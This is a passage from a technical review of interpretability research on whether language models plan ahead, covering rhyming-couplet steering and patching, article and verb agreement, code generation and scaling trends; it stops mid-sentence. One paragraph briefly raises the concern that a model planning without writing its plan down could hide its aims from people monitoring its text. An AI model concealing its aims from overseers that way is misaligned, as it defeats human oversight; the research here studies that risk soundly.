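Replacing the thoughts with random vectors did almost no harm, so the model's ability to find legal moves hardly depends on what its thoughts contain. The thoughts also barely differ from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 would mean they all point in the same direction. The collapse with zeros is weak evidence that the thoughts matter, because the model never encountered such inputs in training. In the larger test, only 19% of its outputs with zeros had the right format, which suggests general damage. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption without making it rely on the thoughts.

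These tests provide little evidence about look-ahead, because a move's legality depends on the present position. Kshirsagar also measured how often the model chose the same move as Stockfish, which would be a better measure if the model played well. But the model matched Stockfish only 9–10% of the time, about what Kshirsagar expects from random legal moves, and training did not improve this. A model that chooses moves this poorly has almost no successful look-ahead for an intervention to disrupt. The model also writes part of its analysis after the thoughts, where it could replace anything the intervention removed.

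The results come from one training run, and unwritten thoughts may matter more in other models. Kshirsagar compares these results with tests on Switch, a model that solves maths problems. On problems that Switch had solved using an unwritten thought, replacing that thought with a random vector lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and removing it lowered accuracy by 19 points. To test whether unwritten thoughts hold a plan in chess, researchers would need a model that plays well and plays worse when they replace its thoughts. They could then swap thoughts between two positions where the same move is legal but fails in one because of a reply several moves later.

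## Planned rhymes in language models

If a chess network looks ahead, it does so within a single forward pass. A language model writes one token per pass, so to plan the end of a sentence, it has to compute information in one pass and use it several passes later, which attention makes possible. Researchers therefore want to know where in the text a model keeps information about a later word, and whether that information affects what it writes.

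Rhyming couplets are well suited to testing for planning because the first line fixes the sound that must end the second but leaves most of the words in between open. The experimenter also knows in advance which word to watch and can check the rhyme in a pronouncing dictionary. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used couplets in which the rhyming word came an average of 8 tokens after the line break.

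A model could complete a couplet by picking possible end words at the line break and writing a line that leads to one of them. It could also write most of the line before choosing an end word that rhymes with the first line. Both methods can produce a good rhyme, so the finished couplet doesn't show which one the model used.

### Features, transcoders and feature circuits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model's individual units, or neurons, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers broke the model's activity into features, which often respond to a single concept.

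They found the features with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs. In the basic version, which Hanna and Ameisen describe, each transcoder imitates one MLP by computing

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input at one token, ĥ approximates the MLP's output, f is a simple non-linear function, and the W and b terms are learned. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature. Training keeps most entries of z at zero on any given input, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it makes more likely.

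Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how they replace the MLPs with the transcoder and trace the computation through it. This produces a feature circuit, or attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the scores of possible next tokens.

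A feature circuit is only a hypothesis about the original model. The transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moved from one token to another. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors add that a circuit describes how a model handled one prompt, not a general algorithm. In the Haiku study, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and the published cases come from these successes. To test their circuits, the researchers changed the features' activity in Haiku itself.

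### A rabbit at the line break

When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Important parts of the circuit for "rabbit" ran through the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features on "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two possible end words, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features were active at the line break and fed into features at the end of the second line that made "rabbit" more likely. The researchers had expected the circuit to show improvisation, with the rhyme and the topic combining only at the last word.

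When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku changed more of the line than its last word. It wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which removes both the rabbit and the comparison. The researchers also traced the circuit for the word "like" in the original line and found that the same "rabbit" features contributed to it.

In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

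The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, Haiku had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. Both lines lead naturally to the injected word, even though neither word rhymes with "light". Some other lines that ended with the injected word were more strained, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

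This is good evidence that Haiku can use a word represented at the line break to organise the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" is more informative than injecting a word because it removes something Haiku had computed without intervention.

It is less clear how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may have improvised in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the right words. The 70% success rate covers only two injected words. One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the idea of such an animal as well as the word.

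### Steering rhymes in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that needs no transcoder to test 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers used first lines from ten rhyme families, each a set of words that rhyme with one another. To steer a model from family A to family B, they calculated

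s = 1.5 · (mean_B − mean_A)

where each mean is the model's average activation, at one layer and one token position, over 85 first lines from that family. They added s at a single token of a new first line and let the model write the second. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

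Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. All but the two weakest at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, which they define to include any representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later word and helps cause it. But giving "wing" the sound of "night" is much like changing the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would also follow the new sound. Steering at the line break better tests whether the model has prepared the rhyme there, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

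The activity of individual features fits this difference. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool related to the transcoder, to find a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature also tends to be active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when no rhyme is left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is not active at that first line break.

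The researchers also tested whether the words before the rhyme make it more likely. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line, so nothing in the prompt indicated that the word should rhyme. Every model still chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the researchers repeated this with lines written under steering, the models favoured the new family at similar rates. The first line's topic can't explain the shift, because steering left that line unchanged. However, an average over lines ending in words like "night" and "light" may carry some of those words' meaning as well as their sound.

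Steering towards a specific word was less effective. Maar and colleagues tested this on a single first line, steering at the line break. They could change the probability of ending on "night" or "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

### Finding a rhyme with a probe and changing it by patching

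Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching to distinguish information present at the line break from information the model uses there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Each model completed 1,200 couplets while its activations were recorded. Probes were trained on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, then tested on the other 200. If a model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first token of the second line. The line-break probe did do better in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish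 from zero.

As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. Accuracy fell steadily with distance to the predicted token. At 8 tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was, so activations do not generally reveal words that far ahead. The line-break probes on couplets did far better at about the same distance.

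This control doesn't show that the models had planned the rhyme. As Ma and Rui acknowledge, attention may simply carry the sound of "fright" to the line break, which could let a probe predict "night" even if the models never used that information.

Patching tests whether a model uses the rhyme information in its activations. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in near-synonyms that don't rhyme, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The meaning barely changes, so the swap mainly tests the rhyme. They ran a model on the "fright" prompt, replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

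The table gives the results when they patched every layer at once at the chosen token, with 20 completions for each pair.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, Gemma-3-27B peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so five pairs give only a rough estimate of how often patching works.

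The evidence that Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models is much stronger. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison by steering the largest model of each family, using ten rhyme families and far more prompts. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85–95% of the time across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Besides Gemma-3-27B, the only model they could steer strongly at the line break was Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

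### How Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the first line's last word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break starts to work at about the same depth. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then mainly use that copy when it generates the second line, which would explain why patching the last word in later layers has little effect. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no such shift.

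Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally uses the copy or only responds when an experimenter inserts a different one. Patching the last word stops working in the later layers, which suggests that Gemma normally uses the copy. If those layers still relied mainly on the last word, patching it there should still work.

The last word may still serve as a backup. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only one of the two positions in Gemma-3-27B, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme well, though it prepared best when both positions were available. It did poorly only when they blocked both.

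To find the attention heads that make the copy, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one head at a time at the line break, which had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much of their attention at the line break went to the last word. For the top three, this was about 95–99%. Replacing the outputs of these three together had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five (three in layer 28 and two in layer 30) produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

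A stricter test isolated the route through those five heads:

1. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations replaced by those from the "fear" prompt, and saved what the five heads then wrote to the line break.
2. They ran the unchanged "fright" prompt and inserted only the saved outputs.

This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break at the best layer. The same test produced no new rhymes with randomly chosen heads or with heads that attended to the comma. Patching MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect.

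These controls are strong evidence that the five heads carry the rhyme in the tested couplets, but the 90% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs. Patching 15 heads instead of five lowered the rate to 32%, so the lower-ranked heads do not simply add to the effect.

Maar and colleagues found attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that seem to carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Two heads attend to both the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they usually affect the choice of word only near the end of that line. The researchers set these heads' outputs to what they would have been under steering, without steering the model itself. In four couplets, this reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on which of two continuations the model favoured.

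### Planning ahead or looking back

The models differ partly because they don't need to copy the rhyme to the line break. They can attend directly to "fright" in the first line at any later point, and most of the open models seem to do this. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied attend to the end of the first line when the second is nearly over, and Gemma-2-2B seems to choose its rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the second line.

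A model that looks back at the first line's rhyme word may still be planning. It could look back at "fright" early in the second line, select "night" and write towards it without using the line break. Maar and colleagues' test with the missing last word suggests that many models prepare for the rhyme to some extent, including models that can't be steered much at the line break. The near-zero patching results in Qwen3 and Llama-3 are therefore evidence against a plan at the line break, but not against planning in general.

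These results also don't show that the models could never use the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched the line break, the original "fright" was still available and may have outweighed the patched copy. A better test would stop the second line from attending to the last word of the first, then patch the line break. If the rhyme changed, that would show the model can use the information that the probes found, even though it normally relies on the last word.

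A model can use the line break without planning. Ma and Rui counted a patch as successful if the second line rhymed with "fear", and a copy of that sound at the line break would be enough to produce the rhyme. The copy would record a constraint from the first line without specifying a later word. The Haiku results are stronger evidence of planning because the features at the line break represent particular words that Haiku has not yet written. Injecting "green" even made Haiku write a second line that didn't rhyme.

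Steering toward a single word worked less well in Gemma than in Haiku, which suggests that Gemma's activations at the line break mainly encode the rhyme sound, with less information about which word will supply it. However, the methods may account for part of the difference, because the Haiku researchers used features that represented specific words, while Maar and colleagues estimated their single-word directions from only a handful of prompts. Applying a transcoder to Gemma-3-27B and looking for features of specific end words at the line break would make the comparison much fairer.

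### A newer Claude model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6. They used a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that turns the description back into an activation. They trained the pair to make the reconstructed activation close to the original.

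The description at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers tested this one by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and used the difference to steer Opus at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

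The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some outputs were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one reconstructed from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although the same method consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suggest that Opus may represent the plan mainly at another layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus may have recalled "rabbit" from its training data.

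The evidence for planned rhymes is weaker for Opus 4.6 than for Haiku. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a current GPT or Gemini model. Outside researchers can't run one because they don't have access to the model's activations.

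## Whether a planned word shapes the words before it

When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model changed the middle of its line as well as the last word. Hanna and Ameisen's general definition of planning in language models requires both kinds of effect. They say a model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce the word more than one token later (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits (backward planning). This is a weaker notion of planning than the one Bush and colleagues tested in Sokoban, because it does not require the model to compare options or evaluate where they lead.

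### Why predicting the later word is not enough

A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city, which would meet the first condition. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital happens to be, so the Austin representation probably doesn't help produce it. The model has looked up a fact early without adjusting the words before it to lead there. The model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 likewise has no need to prepare for a later number.

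*Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why researchers might be able to read a valid future option from a model's activations. The activations may encode how the parts of the task are related, the model may have worked out the option's consequences, or the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one can be true at once.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) treated successful probing for a model's later output as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested a finding of this kind. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from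 a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal did not change.

The models may have kept the relevant information at other tokens, which the patch did not change. Even so, the sentences show little sign of preparation for a particular word. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals.

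### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The main test uses sentences in which an earlier word has to fit a later one. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, which the language model Claude 4 Sonnet generated and they checked by hand. Of these, 353 should continue with "a" and 105 with "an".

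When the correct article was "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, chose "a" for every description, including those that needed "an". The 4-billion-parameter model did better on "an", and the 8-billion-parameter model did better still, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right.

Given the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun over 80% of the time, and even the smallest models had moderate success. Not knowing the noun was therefore not the smaller models' main problem.

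To see how the models chose the article, the researchers used transcoders to break the models' activity into features. They looked for features that were active on the last word of the prompt and either made the expected noun more likely or responded mainly to passages containing it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" fed into features that made "an" more likely. The "accountant" features seem to represent the word in any context, not only when the model is about to write it.

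The researchers then set the noun features to zero in cases where a model had chosen the right article, and raised them to five times their usual strength in cases where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made "an" less likely, and boosting made it much more likely. Zeroing randomly selected features occasionally did some damage too, but boosting random features never produced the improvement. The boosting result is the better evidence, because an arbitrary change is much less likely to improve a model's answer than to spoil it.

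Both interventions had almost no effect on prompts that call for "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the models use it by default. They would then need the noun only when they have to override that default. A model that writes "a therapist" may not have identified the word "therapist" before writing the article. The evidence for planning in this test therefore comes from the 105 descriptions that call for "an".

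Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the connection from noun to article but often fail to use it. Far fewer noun features were active when these models got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

### Ruling out a direct effect

A less interesting possibility is that the output of the accountant features happens to resemble the direction that raises the score of "an". This resemblance, together with a general mechanism that makes both articles likely after "is", would be enough to select the right article without an intermediate step that connects nouns to articles.

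Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. Zeroing then did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

They also boosted the noun features while the models continued unrelated story fragments. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" directly before it. This is further evidence against a direct effect, but it also shows that activating a noun's features is not enough to make a model prepare for the noun. The accountant features lead the model to choose "an" in a sentence where an article is already due.

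The mechanism does not carry over to every language task. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions had little effect because few noun features were active. Results were better in Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, but this test used only ten sentences.

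### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

A model might treat "an accountant" as a single word that spans several tokens. Choosing "an" would then be the first step in writing that word and would not require a separate plan for "accountant", just as a person who types "acc" does not separately plan the rest of the word.

Hanna and Ameisen respond with a second task, in which the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". A model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The two smallest models failed to produce "is", the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the two largest were always right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Zeroing and boosting the features for the number had the expected effects, but again only when the correct verb was the less common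 one, "is".

This answers the stored-phrase objection but not another one. The model has to compute how many dogs remain to choose the verb, whether or not it will write the number. A representation of "one dog left" could produce both "is" and "1" without being a plan to write "1". It would still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because it causes the later word and the earlier one that fits it. Similarly, a model may identify the accountant simply by processing the description.

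A better test would let the model end its sentence in more than one way and check whether its choice of ending determines the earlier words. Maar and colleagues included such questions in their test of "a" and "an", which covered 23 models. For example, "What large mammal is endangered?" could be answered with "a whale" or "an elephant". They steered the models as they had for rhymes, using the difference in average activations between questions that call for each noun. In all 23 models, including those with 1 billion parameters, steering towards a noun also shifted the article towards the one that fits that noun.

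They conclude that this kind of planning begins in smaller models than earlier work had suggested. However, the steering vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of questions. If a model already predicts "an" as the next word, the vector includes that prediction too, so steering can change the article without the noun causing the change. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions on noun features avoid much of this problem.

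Maar and colleagues also ran a small is/are test on Gemma-3-27B, with mixed results. After a question about seven keys of which four were lost, steering from "3" towards "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Adding "is" to the prompt never led it to write "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But across all the test questions whose answer was 3, the model switched to "1" only 9% of the time. When the answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3, so in those cases the verb evidently changed without the planned number changing.

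### New rhymes in lines that do not prepare for them

A model has much more freedom when writing a couplet than when choosing an article or a verb, because it can lead up to a rhyme in many ways. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

To test forward planning, the researchers found features for the rhyme's sound at the end of a couplet's first line. They set these features to −3 times their normal value and added the rhyme features of another couplet at 7 times their normal value. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect because the models often fail to rhyme at all, so the features influence a word several tokens later.

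The test for backward planning compares two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering. Suppose the normal line leads up to "laid" and the steering favours words like "night". If the model plans backwards, the steered line should lead naturally to "night". The researchers removed the last word of each line and let the model supply a new one, still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from both lines, so the steered line did not prepare for it any better than the normal line did.

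The steering did change the words in the middle of the line. In the larger models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. A representation can therefore change the words before a rhyme without making them fit the rhyme any better, so a test that only checks whether those words change can give a false positive for planning.

The models' circuits also suggest that they select the rhyme late, when features that signal the approaching end of a line make them attend to the first line. When the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

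Maar and colleagues, by contrast, found some preparation for the rhyme in every model, including Qwen-3 models, when they had the models fill in a missing last word. Differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results. In the fill-in test, the models could not see the first line, so only the second line could make the rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen apparently left the first line in place and kept steering, which strongly favoured the new rhyme after either version of the second line and could have hidden a small difference between them. Their results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards backward planning. Qwen-3 probably prepares for its rhymes a little, but much less than Haiku did in the published examples.

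### Phrases of a few words

Some couplet circuits in the larger models contained features for a specific word that became active shortly before the model wrote that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the models use such features to plan a short phrase, though not a whole line.

They boosted these features while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. In one story, without steering, a girl saw a cat and began to follow it. With steering towards "night", she saw a cat "in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream", where the earlier words clearly lead up to the last one.

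The researchers counted a result as successful if the text contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted to fit the word. Larger models succeeded more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three criteria in only about 10% of cases. Boosting a feature too strongly could make a model repeat the word or insert it where it didn't fit. The researchers also had to judge by hand whether a phrase had adapted, and common phrases like "in the night" may reflect a tendency to write certain words together. The researchers consider the role of these features uncertain.

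Researchers could extend the test to longer distances with a task from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026). In this task, a model must write a sentence of a set length that ends in a set word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The model studied in the paper almost always hits target lengths below 11 words, and at 24 words its median error is still under four words. The paper uses the task to study how models keep track of length, but researchers could also suppress the representation of "telescope" partway through the sentence and see whether the words before the ending stop leading up to it.

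### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in Gemma-2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. They contrast it with improvisation, in which a model chooses each token only when it gets there. Their method examines features that contribute to the next token and applies two criteria:

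- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's output direction, d, ranks some later token among the words it promotes most.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting a multiple of that direction from the activations at an earlier token, so that h becomes h − αd, changes the next token and at least one token after it, and removes the later token from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes a later token but affects the output only immediately before that token counts as improvisation. The researchers left a case unclassified if the later token already appeared in the prompt or if the intervention produced nonsense.

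In the first test, the model completed the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seem to have combined only at the last word.

The code results were more varied. Nainani and colleagues selected 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. Because so many were unclassified, the 13 planned cases give only a rough idea of how often the model plans. They found no clear rule for when the model planned or improvised, and it sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next in the same program.

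In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second item and wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model was choosing the comma after "marks". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, leaving out the instruction to sort by the second item. In another problem, the model's correct solution sorted some digits. Suppressing features for "sort" made it look for the largest digit instead.

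These examples suggest planning, but a change to the next token alone can meet the second criterion. Once the model has written a closing bracket instead of a comma, the rest of the line has to change and the "1" has no place to appear, even if the model was not preparing for anything. The interpretation then depends on whether the feature represents the later "1". Nainani and colleagues found that some features that met both criteria also promoted unrelated words, and they report no comparison with random features.

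One of their main examples also conflicts with their appendix. They say the model opens a formula because it plans to write a "2", but the appendix lists "1" as the token they suppressed. If the appendix is right, they should have left the case unclassified under their own rules, because "1" already appears in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet test is stricter because it checks whether the new words suit the new ending, not just whether they differ.

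### Does planning grow with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning emerges as models get larger. Ma and Rui tested Qwen-3 models of the same sizes on couplets by patching in activations from a line with a different rhyme.

| Qwen-3 model | Chooses "an" when needed | Chooses "is" when needed | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
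|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Never | Fails | 1% | 7% |
| 1.7B | Never | Fails | 15% | 2% |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly below chance | 42% | 7% |
| 8B | More often | Always | 53% | 2% |
| 14B | Over 80% | Always | 63% | 7% |

Three of the four columns rise steadily, which is good evidence that larger Qwen-3 models are better at making one word agree with another, but weaker evidence that they plan further ahead. Larger models are better at grammar and rhyme in general, and patching the first line's last word also changes the rhyme in a model that looks back at that word only when choosing the rhyme. The results at the line break, where a prepared rhyme would be easiest to recognise, show no trend.

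Size matters less in other model families. In Llama-3, patching the last word was 87% effective at 3 billion parameters and 75% effective at 70 billion. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, but the much larger Llama-3-70B does not. Differences in architecture or training must therefore matter too, though nobody has identified which ones.

Extending the trend to today's leading models would be a guess, because they are much larger than 14 billion parameters and their training differs in many ways. The tests also can't measure further improvement once a model always chooses "is" correctly. The Haiku results suggest that some models prepare whole lines, but Haiku belongs to a different model family, and its results can't show that size is the reason.

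Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan separately for each task, starting with those that are common and matter most for its training, and that a larger model has room to learn more of them. They do not think that Qwen-3 has a single planning mechanism that strengthens with size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* also finds that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. If planning is learned task by task, we can infer little from a result for articles or rhymes about whether the same model plans a program or a deception. Hanna and Ameisen mention deception because a model that plans without writing its plan down could hide its aims from people who monitor its text. They saw little complex planning of any kind in Qwen-3.

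### Training and the pressure to plan

Ordinary training may put little pressure on a language model to plan. The model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the real token, whatever it predicted. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it gets a small penalty for that token, but the text still supplies "an" and the model can go on to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen cite *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) for the idea that supplying the real tokens reduces this pressure.

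When a model learns from its own output through reinforcement learning, a bad opening can leave it with no good way to finish, and the lower reward discourages the opening as well as the ending. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may push a model more strongly toward planning, but they did not test this.

Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions offer some indirect evidence. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning for rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen's results were mixed. The base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at "an", while the tuned ones were much better at "is", perhaps because their later training included more mathematics.

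The base version of Gemma-2 2B solved all 11 problems where the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where the tuned model had planned. If the six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been in the planned group only about 1% of the time. But the planned problems may just have been harder. Nainani and colleagues also found signs of planning in the base model, sometimes towards the wrong token. In one problem, the base model favoured both a correct formula and an incorrect one, and suppressing the features for the incorrect formula led it to the right answer. They conclude that tuning improves a model's choice among plans but does not create the ability to plan.

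None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a model learning from its own output, because tuning also changes the data the model sees. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one on finished solutions and the other on rewards for its own attempts. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, the second copy should write openings that suit a later word more often than the first, and suppressing its representation of that word should change those openings more than it does in the first copy.

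## Plans that span several written steps

In the rhyme and grammar tests, the later word comes no more than a line after the point where the model might plan it. Language models also write proofs, programs and lists of actions that run to hundreds of tokens. A program may import a library in its first line for a function that comes forty lines later, and researchers want to know whether the model already represents that function when it writes the import. Such questions are much easier to test in chess and Sokoban than in text, and much of the evidence about longer text comes from probes.

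### What games supply and text lacks

| What the tests need | Chess and Sokoban | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| A place to look for a later step | The square where it happens | The step has no token until the model writes it |
| A known best line | One winning continuation, or a short list of routes | Many different proofs or programs are correct |
| A small change with a known effect | A pawn that blocks a checkmate | One new word can change the length, topic and wording of the whole answer |
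| One scored answer | The probability of a move, or a solved level | The quality of the answer depends on hundreds of tokens |

The biggest obstacle to finding these plans is probably that they have no fixed place in the text. Even in couplets, where the line break is a natural place to look for the coming rhyme, Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models relied on the information there. A program has dozens of candidate positions, with no strong reason to prefer any of them.

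When a task has many correct answers, researchers can't easily tell whether an intervention has changed the model's plan or only its style. For example, if an intervention makes the model write a recursive function instead of a loop, both versions may pass every test.

To study behaviour that no single token reveals, Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, and tracing which earlier features contribute to it. The researcher would first have to show that the direction controls that action.

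Once a model has written an early step such as "sort the list, then compare neighbours", the plan becomes part of the input to every later pass. Removing an internal copy of the plan might then change nothing, and a probe might recover the plan only because the model has already stated it. To test for an unwritten plan, researchers have to intervene before the model writes that early step and let it regenerate all the text from that point.

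### Work done for later tokens

A model's activations at one token often help it predict later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible reasons. The model may compute something specifically for later use, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help it predict the next token may also happen to help later, which they call breadcrumbs.

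To separate the two, they intervened on training instead of on activations. Normally, the prediction error at each token adjusts the model's computation at that token and at the earlier tokens it drew on. If ℓ_j is the error at token j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at token i, training follows the gradient

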